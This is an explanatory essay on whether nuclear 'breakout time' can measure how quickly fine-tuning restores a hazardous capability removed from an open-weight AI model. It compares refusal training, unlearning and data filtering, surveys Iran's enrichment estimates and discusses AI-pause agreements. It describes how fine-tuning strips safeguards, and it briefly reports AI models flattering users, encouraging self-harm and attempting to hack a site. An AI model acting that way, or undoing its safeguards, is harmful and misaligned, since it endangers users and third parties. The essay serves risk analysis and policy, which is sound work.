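# Breakout time as a measure for open-weight AI models: how quickly fine-tuning could restore a removed hazardous capability

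## What is an open-weight model, and what does it mean to remove a capability from one?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. Many of the best-known ones are language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests. A hazardous capability is an ability that would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers sometimes try to remove such a capability before they publish a model, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further, which can bring the capability back.

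In nuclear policy, breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. Can a similar measure show how long a hazardous capability stays removed from an AI model that anyone can download and retrain? If so, do the published retraining experiments support figures that a developer or a government could use?

### Weights, tokens and steps

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine what output the model produces for a given input. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the weights and the tokens so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

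Training sets the weights. A computer runs the model on existing text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Each update is called a step. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, covers trillions of tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during this stage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

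Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It takes far less computation than pre-training because it starts from weights that already work. People use it to adapt models to tasks such as legal drafting and medical note-taking, or to a minority language. Researchers measure fine-tuning in steps or in tokens. The total number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the tokens in each step, so 100 steps of 1,000 tokens and 10 steps of 10,000 tokens both come to 100,000 tokens. A step count is therefore hard to interpret without the size of each step.

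Fine-tuning works the same way whatever the data contain. Someone with harmful aims can use it to undo a model's safeguards, the measures its developer built in to keep a hazardous capability from being used. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this happened with ordinary, harmless data.

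### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Users of an open-weight model have their own copy of the weights, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune the models, but on the developer's machines and under its supervision.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it, but AI developers who publish weights mostly withhold the training data and much of the code. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The missing parts hardly matter for fine-tuning,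 because the weights are enough. Licences also do less to prevent misuse than one might hope. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recounts allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual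 misuse, but copies remain on private machines and other sites.

For a similar reason, the developer of an open-weight model can't correct a flaw for all users at once, as the developer of a closed model can. The open-weight developer can only publish a better version, and anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old file.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model. A company that runs its own model can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can also place filters around the model that block dangerous requests and answers. A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but anyone running the model can leave them out, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described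 these losses as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

### Why developers publish weights anyway

Some research, including some safety research, is impossible without the weights. To study how a model arrives at its answers, scientists need to look at the calculation inside it, which they cannot do through an interface that returns only text. Stephen Casper, whose own work is largely about making safeguards harder to undo, said in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that it was "really hard to overstate just how beneficial this is".

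A simpler reason to use open-weight models is cost. AISI compared pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. At list prices, Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, cost $15.17 per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Open models also give their users independence. A hospital or a ministry can run one on its own premises without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can alter or withdraw it. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

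Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI models attempted to hack into Hugging Face in 2026, the site repelled the attack partly with the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which sells closed models, criticise the Chinese developer Z.AI for releasing a model with strong hacking abilities and, in their view, no meaningful safeguards. But they accept that those abilities can also help people secure their own systems.

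Whether these benefits justify a given release depends on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. But the passage they cite covers only models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and it adds that the judgement depends on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues leave out these qualifications, which matter because their framework is about the most capable open models. Removal is appealing because if a developer could take out the dangerous capability and leave the rest, even a powerful model might count as "not capable enough to be dangerous".

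### How close open models are to closed ones

By late 2026 the best open models were months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general performance index and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer.

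The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index for the first months of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Part of that difference may be because public questions can end up in training data and inflate scores. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of three to twelve months, depending on the capability.

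A general index is at best a rough guide to hazardous capabilities, and figures for cyberattack skills are more relevant. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed models on these skills. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

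One model can also lag by different amounts in different subjects. British and American government testers measured how well Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, a much wider gap than one would expect from its general results. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so few such answers would have been available to copy. This is conjecture, though it fits the scores. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

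AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, while they have the strongest tools and attackers do not yet have an unguarded equivalent. Breakout time for a released model would be a separate interval, beginning only once the open model exists and its developer has tried to remove the capability.

### Three procedures called removal

Developers and researchers use "removing a capability" to mean refusal training, unlearning or data filtering. These procedures leave the model in different states, and the most important difference for fine-tuning is whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

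Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. After pre-training, the developer trains the model on examples of dangerous questions answered with refusals, until it also refuses similar questions. The model keeps the underlying knowledge, so the developer has not strictly removed the capability, and fine-tuning that reverses the refusals makes it usable again.

Unlearning also starts from a finished model, but it targets the knowledge itself. The developer trains the model further so that it does badly on a particular subject, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. It is uncertain whether this removes the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is difficult to remove from a model, or even to change substantially, once the model has absorbed it. They also suspect that there may be fundamental limits to what any later training can achieve.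 A model that fails every question on a subject may have lost the information, or only the connection between the question and the answer, and its test scores would look the same either way. If the information is gone, fine-tuning would have to teach the subject again; otherwise it would only have to restore that connection.

Some researchers have proposed a variation in which the developer trains the model on false information about a dangerous procedure, so that it gives wrong answers. The original knowledge may remain in the model in this case too.

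In data filtering, the developer finds hazardous material in the pre-training text and removes it before training, so that the model does not learn it. If the filter works, the knowledge is absent from the weights, and anyone trying to restore it by fine-tuning needs data that contain it. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is, and breakout time depends heavily on the answer.

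Filters are imperfect. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Casper and colleagues review, built one that used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. In some subjects, dangerous and useful knowledge also overlap. Defenders in computer security, for example, need to know much of what attackers know, and researchers do not yet know whether filtering can remove the knowledge needed for attack and leave the knowledge needed for defence. They also do not know how far a model can piece together a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless.

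Even if a filter removes all hazardous text from a model's training data, the model can still use such text when a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats, and it could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a text containing the answer. A user who already has the right documents may therefore have part of the capability before any fine-tuning.

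## What does breakout time measure in nuclear policy?

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for its first weapon, starting from its present stocks and equipment. Nuclear analysts therefore also have to assess how much of the capability the state already has. Every country has a breakout time, as the Arms Control Association noted in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), but the term comes up mostly in discussions of Iran, whose enrichment plants could have made material for a bomb as well as fuel for reactors.

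In law, a state breaks out when it abandons its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Simon Henderson, writing for the Washington Institute, an American think tank, also gives a technical sense, in which a state breaks out if it gains nuclear weapons capability before diplomacy or military action can stop it. Breakout time therefore matters mainly in comparison with the time other governments would need to notice and respond.

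### Stockpile, capacity and finish

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that weapons and most reactors depend on. Enrichment raises that share, usually to less than 5 per cent for power station fuel and to about 90 per cent for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, explains that the time needed to reach weapons grade depends on how much enriched uranium a state starts with, how enriched it is, and how much enrichment the state's plants can do. To calculate a breakout time, analysts also have to decide how much material is enough for a weapon.

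They usually choose one "significant quantity". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses this term for the approximate amount of material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, one significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Some sources give about 27 kilograms instead, because they count all the uranium and not just the uranium-235. About 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to slightly over 90 per cent contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet by the former IAEA safeguards official Olli Heinonen, uses the larger figure. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) sets the threshold at 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in total, which contains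 slightly less than a significant quantity. The difference is only about a tenth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The IAEA adopted the significant quantity to plan its inspections, which must be frequent enough that nobody could divert that much material between visits. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the advisers who proposed the values in 1977 called them provisional guidelines. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common practice of treating them as the minimum needed for a bomb. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms and the US Department of Energy uses 4. If the IAEA also used 4, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers the agency already chronically underfunded. The amount of material used to define breakout is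 therefore partly an administrative convention.

### A worked example

Analysts measure the effort needed to enrich uranium in separative work units. The number of units a job takes depends on how much uranium the plant processes and how far it changes the enrichment. A plant's capacity is the number of units it can supply in a year.

Henderson's example for the Washington Institute assumes that Iran has a capacity of 6,000 units a year and starts with uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent. Each kilogram of 90 per cent uranium then takes 17.70 units to produce, so Iran could make about 339 kilograms a year, containing about 305 kilograms of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so Iran could produce about 12 a year, and the first would take one month.

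Breakout time depends heavily on the starting stockpile. From natural uranium, each kilogram of the same product would take 170.42 units, so a plant of the same size would need nearly ten times as long. The Arms Control Association estimates that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser of Princeton University have called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". A state can therefore shorten its breakout time by accumulating enriched uranium, without building anything.

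### Why negotiators wanted a year

In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The agreement restricted both inputs to the calculation. For 15 years Iran was to hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, and for 10 years it was to enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. The US government estimated that these limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year for the first decade.

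The year was meant to leave time for a response. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the US National Security Council, later wrote that it should be long enough "to generate an international response to any Iranian move to build weapons", according to an April 2026 version of the Congressional Research Service briefing. Heinonen divided the year into detection time and action time. If Iran did not try to hide its work, he thought inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If it did, inspectors would have to rely on environmental samples, and the first results would take at least two months. A second round of samples and Iran's explanations would take at least another month, and governments might then have only three or four months left. This reasoning depends on inspectors, and nobody sends inspectors to check released AI models.

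The one-year figure also had a political purpose. Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in Barack Obama's White House, said the administration needed it to "sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". FPRI, an American foreign policy institute, quoted him in a 2015 article that called the number meaningless. A State Department official viewed it more favourably, but also told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the timeline had become "an important political yardstick".

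The estimated breakout time also depended on which centrifuges Iran would use. Albright and Burkhard, of the Institute for Science and International Security, calculated 12.4 months for January 2016, when the limits took effect. For that figure, they assumed, as the US Department of Energy did, that Iran would bring only its oldest type of centrifuge back out of storage. If Iran also reinstalled about 1,000 better ones, the breakout time fell to seven or eight months. Albright and Burkhard considered this more likely, and Iran did reinstall some of the better centrifuges soon after it began to breach the limits in 2019.

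### From a year to less than a week

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran was exceeding the agreement's limits. As Iran enriched more uranium, to higher levels and with better centrifuges, published estimates of its breakout time fell quickly. In June 2022, Albright and Burkhard put it at zero in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*.

| Date of estimate | Breakout time | Source |
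|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2 to 3 months | Arms Control Association |
| January 2016 | about 12 months | US government, cited by Albright and Burkhard |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as 1 week | State Department official, cited by the Congressional Research Service |
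| June 2022 | zero | Albright and Burkhard |
| May 2025 | probably less than 1 week | US Defense Intelligence Agency, cited by the Congressional Research Service |

These figures do not all come from the same calculation. The February 2020 figure is a range because Albright and Burkhard did not know whether the uranium in the stockpile averaged 3.5 or 4.5 per cent, and they took the midpoint of the two results. The June 2022 figure is zero because Iran by then had slightly more than a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and Albright and Burkhard judged that Iran could make an explosive device from it without enriching it further. They wrote that Iran would still need a few weeks to reach 90 per cent. The State Department's estimate of one week for weapons-grade material was therefore shorter than theirs, although their headline figure was lower.

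### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged every known enrichment plant except possibly one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the IAEA the day before the bombing began, but inspectors have never seen it. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* that attacks hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

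The stockpile is also uncertain. The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). But the agency has been unable to check the material since June 2025. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment.

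No working agreement has replaced the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the Congressional Research Service describes as effectively no longer in force. Iran repeated in a June 2026 memorandum with the United States that it would not develop nuclear weapons. But by the end of July, JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026), which argues for a more aggressive American policy, described President Trump's framework deal with Iran as "now-defunct".

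The Congressional Research Service said in October 2026 that the effect of the strikes on Iran's ability to produce a weapon was unclear, and gave no official breakout estimate more recent than May 2025. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) cites Reuters for an American intelligence assessment that Iran would need nine months to a year, compared with three to six months before June 2025. That estimate had not changed after two months of war in 2026. It includes the time to build the bomb as well as produce the material, so it cannot be compared with the earlier figure of "less than one week" for the material alone.

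The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) explains that a firm breakout figure is hard to give because nobody outside Iran knows for certain which materials and centrifuges survived, and the IAEA had already lost track of centrifuge production in 2021. Albright and Burkhard could take their figures for stocks and installed capacity from the IAEA's quarterly reports. Without inspections, analysts can still calculate breakout time, but they have to guess those figures.

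### What critics say the number leaves out

The most common criticism of breakout time is that it leaves out the time a state would need to build an explosive device and, probably, fit it to a missile. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) estimated that this would take another 6 to 18 months. When the 2015 agreement was concluded, American intelligence estimated a year, but assumed that Iran could do this work while it was enriching uranium, so enrichment and weapon-building together would still take about a year. Later estimates differ even more. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that American analysts expected Iran to need at least three months to assemble a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought it could make a crude device in 15 days. These estimates differ partly because a crude device would only have to explode, and Iran would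 not need to be able to deliver it.

Albright and Burkhard have a practical reason for measuring only the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a weapon. Iran would probably build the weapon itself at secret sites, and outsiders might learn nothing about it until a test. Enrichment may therefore be the last stage at which anyone could reliably intervene, which would make the time until it ends worth measuring. Politicians and journalists often call this the time to a bomb, which makes less sense because it leaves out the time needed to build the weapon.

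Critics also doubt that any state would rush to make a single weapon. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, though broadly favourable to the measure, calls the first bomb the most precarious moment for a new nuclear state, because it invites attack while the state has little ability to strike back. A state that wanted to test one device and keep another would need two significant quantities. Crisis Group concluded that this would double the breakout time, but production does not always run at a steady rate. In June 2022 Albright and Burkhard expected Iran to have enough for a second weapon within a month, a third after six weeks, a fourth after 2.75 months and a fifth only after six months. A state with a short breakout time for one bomb may therefore need much longer for several, and the usual figure does not show how much longer.

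The calculation can also make enrichment look easier than it is. Henderson says his one-month example assumes perfect performance, which he considers unlikely. Albright and Burkhard adjust for breakages and inefficiency, and warn that breakout times calculated without such adjustments are far too short. They call their result a "credible worst-case estimate", so the objection applies less to them than to the simple division in the worked example. Still, experts can disagree widely about similar limits. The US government was aiming for a breakout time of a year in the 2015 talks, but Heinonen calculated that the terms reported in the press could leave Iran with only seven or eight months.

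### Secret sites, intentions and lasting knowledge

Official estimates of a year covered only Iran's declared plants. American intelligence long thought that Iran would be more likely to use secret ones, which Heinonen calls a "sneak-out". Crisis Group points out that Iran built both of its main enrichment plants covertly and declared them only after Western intelligence had exposed them. It lists North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania among the states that tried a secret route. A state could also enrich uranium part of the way at a declared plant and finish at a secret one. In 2020, Albright and Burkhard calculated a breakout time of 3.1 months for a hypothetical secret plant. But response time depends on detection, and inspectors may not detect a plant they do not know about. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described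 evidence of secret production in Iran.

Breakout time also measures what a state could do, not whether it will. Iran's record supports this criticism. In 2015 Crisis Group observed that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without Iran rushing to build a bomb. By March 2022 it had fallen to about a week, yet in 2025 American intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that people might use breakout time to justify a military strike, because it suggests that a state must be stopped before it reaches a significant quantity.

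Analysts also disagree about what the extra months would achieve. Crisis Group argued that it made little practical difference whether breakout took 6, 12 or 24 months, because the United States could launch air strikes within days. FPRI, which was more hawkish, also thought a few weeks would be enough for military action, and doubted that diplomacy could succeed once a breakout had begun. But a longer breakout time matters more to governments that hope to avoid a war. FPRI quotes Albright's argument that a very short one would leave force as the only possible response.

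The last objection is that an agreement can remove uranium and dismantle centrifuges, but engineers will remember how to build and run them. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment warned that Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges "cannot be erased", so restoring the 2015 agreement would not restore its full value. State Department officials agreed that returning to the 2015 limits would leave breakout time under a year. The blog post *Coming Up Short* uses a deliberately crude model to estimate that even if Iran gave up all its centrifuges and enriched uranium, breakout would still take only about six or seven months, because Iran could now install better machines much faster than in 2015. The model assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges in storage or can make them quickly, which is doubtful after the strikes.

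Responsible Statecraft's *Don't listen to Iran deal opponents' phony complaints about 'breakout'* replied to an earlier version of this argument. It said opponents should have compared a possible breakout time of six months with the month or so Iran would need without any agreement, rather than with the former year. This is a good defence of signing an agreement, but it does not address the point about knowledge, that identical limits give less time once a state has learned to rebuild.

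### The case for a common scale

Supporters of the measure accept many of these limitations. Brookings describes breakout timelines as "usefully quantitative, permitting ready comparisons between scenarios". Negotiators had to weigh limits on centrifuges against limits on uranium stockpiles, which have no common unit. Converting both into months of breakout time let them compare one package of limits with another. A State Department official gave the Congressional Research Service a similar reason, calling breakout "a useful analytic framework" for the negotiations on enrichment.

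Such comparisons can be correct even when the estimates behind them are too inaccurate for a forecast. If an analyst overestimates the output of every centrifuge by 10%, all the breakout times will be too short, but the ranking of two proposals may well stay the same. *Coming Up Short* uses its crude model to compare proposed limits with those of 2015. Even supporters of the knowledge objection use this common scale when they express what Iran has learned as months lost from the breakout time.

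Some errors do not cancel out when comparing proposals, however. Uncertainty about whether Iran would reinstall its better centrifuges affected the estimate for the 2015 agreement far more than it would have affected one for a deal that required Iran to destroy them. The US government also set a minimum breakout time of one year because it thought a response might take that long. To tell whether a deal met that minimum, it needed an accurate estimate of the number of months.

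## What would breakout time mean for a released AI model?

In AI policy, breakout time has so far mostly meant the time a state would need to cheat on an agreement to limit AI development. The clearest definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt work on the most advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define breakout time as how long an actor would take to carry out a particular prohibited activity. They offer research questions rather than estimates, such as how long China or North Korea would need to make an advanced AI chip in secret, or how long a state would need to build a hidden data centre. They also ask how long breakout time needs to be, which, as with Iran, depends on how quickly other governments could respond.

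### A state that cheats on a pause

The same institute has drafted an agreement using this reasoning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries could keep their existing AI chips, but inspectors would check what they used them for.

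Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that this leaves breakout time too short, because a country that defied the agreement would already own the machines. If the coalition decommissioned existing chips and the industry that makes them, they think a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed. They still prefer the milder version because it preserves the use of today's AI, and they expect good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough.

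Some advocates of a pause would copy the way the Iran agreement set its limits. They argue that the limit on permitted models should be low enough that a violator would need two or three years to get from a permitted model to a dangerous one, so that governments would still have one year if the estimate were badly wrong. If a pause allowed any model that is still safe, they argue, a violator might reach a dangerous one very quickly. Tighter limits on chips could make up for a more capable permitted model, much as negotiators with Iran weighed centrifuges against uranium.

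This argument assumes that progress speeds up near the danger level, because AI helps build better AI. Enriched uranium does not help enrich more uranium, and the last stretch to weapons grade is short only because most of the work comes earlier.

A state might also leave an agreement openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the notice period should at least give the remaining members time to stay ahead of the departing state. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt AI data centre would take 12 months. A four-month notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

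*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the most developed calculation of the idea. In its example, the leading country pauses and a rival six months behind secretly continues. The rival takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it had been learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. In a simplified version, the catch-up time in months is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and u is the ratio of the rival's progress from that learning to its progress from its own research when the leader pauses. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9, so about 80 per cent of the rival's progress at the time of the pause comes from learning from the leader.

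Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a rival that starts cheating later catches up sooner. It would need 12 months if it began at once, 8.61 if it waited a year and 5.74 if it waited two. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough in the first month but too slow a year later.

Gan also works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. If a country has w months to respond, monitoring must be able to detect a secret programme at an average rate of at least 0.383/w per month, where 0.383 reflects how tempting it is to cheat. With 12 months to respond, the minimum rate is about 0.032, which is enough to deter cheating in the example even though it gives only a 32 per cent chance of catching the violator in time. Neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056, so the agreement stops being worthwhile once the response time drops below 6.89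 months, which happens in month 18.9.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values the example gives to survival and strategic control. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, even though the leader would still be first to reach the most advanced level in the model if it waited out a 36-month pause while the rival overtook it.

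All these proposals concern states, and the chips or data centres they would need. Nobody appears to have published a definition of breakout time for a model whose weights are already public. Barnett and Scher come closest when, in asking which computers to monitor, they point out that if fine-tuning could make a model dangerous, even a small amount of computing would be enough to worry about. Applying breakout time to released weights would therefore be a new use of the term, with no established method.

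### The parts of the calculation

| Part | Nuclear breakout | Pause between states | Released model | Does the released model have a clear counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Enriched uranium and centrifuges | Permitted models and existing chips | Published weights, plus the downloader's data, skill and computing | Partly |
| Finish | One significant quantity | A prohibited training run or level of capability | A recovery threshold on a test | Partly |
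| Rate of progress | Separative work units per year | Research progress, which depends on chips and methods | Fine-tuning steps or tokens per day | Partly |
| Actor | One known state | A known state | Anyone with a copy of the weights | No |
| Observer | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Inspectors and the other parties | Nobody with regular access | No |

Like a uranium stockpile, published weights contain work that nobody has to repeat. How much work remains to restore a removed capability depends on how the developer removed it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, so a little more fine-tuning can revive a hidden capability. A model with only refusal training is therefore like a stockpile close to weapons grade, while a model trained on well-filtered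 data would be more like natural uranium.

But inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and calculate how much work is left. Researchers have no comparable way to measure how much of a capability remains in a model's weights. They find out by trying to restore it, so they learn the starting state and the breakout time from the same experiment. The result depends on how well they tried.

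A recovery threshold can be as precise as a significant quantity, and both have to be chosen. But the threshold is less closely tied to a weapon, because a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whereas a score on a proxy test only suggests that a model could help someone build a weapon. Whoever sets the threshold also has to specify whether it measures the model's knowledge or its answers to users, because fine-tuning that only removes refusals changes the answers without adding knowledge.

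Measuring the rate of progress takes experiments, because a day's fine-tuning does not necessarily restore the same amount of capability each time. Anyone can measure how many tokens a computer processes in a day, but unlike separative work units, tokens measure only the effort put in.

A bigger problem is deciding whose breakout time to measure. Breakout estimates for Iran could draw on reports about one country's equipment, but an open-weight model has an unknown number of users with very different resources. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a paper that models the costs and benefits of releasing weights, Commey (2026) assumes that sophisticated adversaries can strip out a model's built-in safeguards, while the same safeguards still deter some opportunistic ones. One model would then have a breakout time near zero for the first group and a much longer one for the second, so an estimate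 would mean very little unless it specified the group.

As for the observer, a user has no duty to declare a fine-tuning run, and no inspector has a right to visit.

### Three different intervals

Even with those parts settled, "breakout time" could refer to at least three intervals.

**Fine-tuning time** is the time needed to bring a model past a recovery threshold. It equals the number of tokens needed divided by the number the computer processes per second. If recovery took a million tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, a machine that processed 1,000 tokens a second would finish in about 17 minutes, and one that processed 100 a second would take nearly three hours. The safeguard would be equally strong in both cases. Researchers can compare safeguards by the amount of fine-tuning they withstand without knowing who will download the model, but they must assume a particular machine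 to convert that amount into a time.

This interval is the closest equivalent to nuclear breakout time. It covers the recovery of a critical ingredient but not the rest of the work on a weapon. It also excludes the time someone might spend on finding suitable data and on failed attempts, just as a simple enrichment calculation assumes that every centrifuge works.

**Circulation time** runs from the release of the weights until a restored copy is available to other people. It depends on how hard the fine-tuning is and whether anyone wants to restore the capability and share the result. A weak safeguard could last for months if nobody tried to remove it. The more people try, the sooner one of them is likely to succeed. If ten people worked independently, each with a constant chance of success over time and an average wait of ten months, the first success would take one month on average. Nuclear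 breakout time isn't shortened in this way, because it is measured for one state.

Adam Hadley, who directs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in CTC Sentinel (2026) that large open-weight models had lost their guardrails within days of release. Altered copies circulate on the same public sites as the originals, and Casper counts about 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Hadley's examples concern models that stopped refusing requests, so they do not show how soon people would restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out before training. Hadley notes that altered models can perform worse than the originals, so a copy that no longer refuses may still fall short of a recovery threshold.

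Once a restored copy circulates, other users can download it instead of fine-tuning the model themselves. But the capability may have returned earlier, because someone who restored it for their own use would have strong reason to keep it secret. A breakout time estimated from the first public copy would then be too long.

The circulation clock starts when the weights are published, which may be later than the model's first release. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. Nobody outside the company could alter the model before then. Even after publication, not everyone could use the weights straight away, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run the model. Commey observes that for people without such equipment, a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable".

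**Weapon time** is the time until someone has a usable weapon. For a biological weapon, this includes obtaining materials and doing laboratory work, which a language model cannot do by itself. A cyberattack may need no physical work, but an attacker still has to choose a target, get into it, stay there and avoid discovery. Commey points out that benchmark scores measure only the first step in such a chain.

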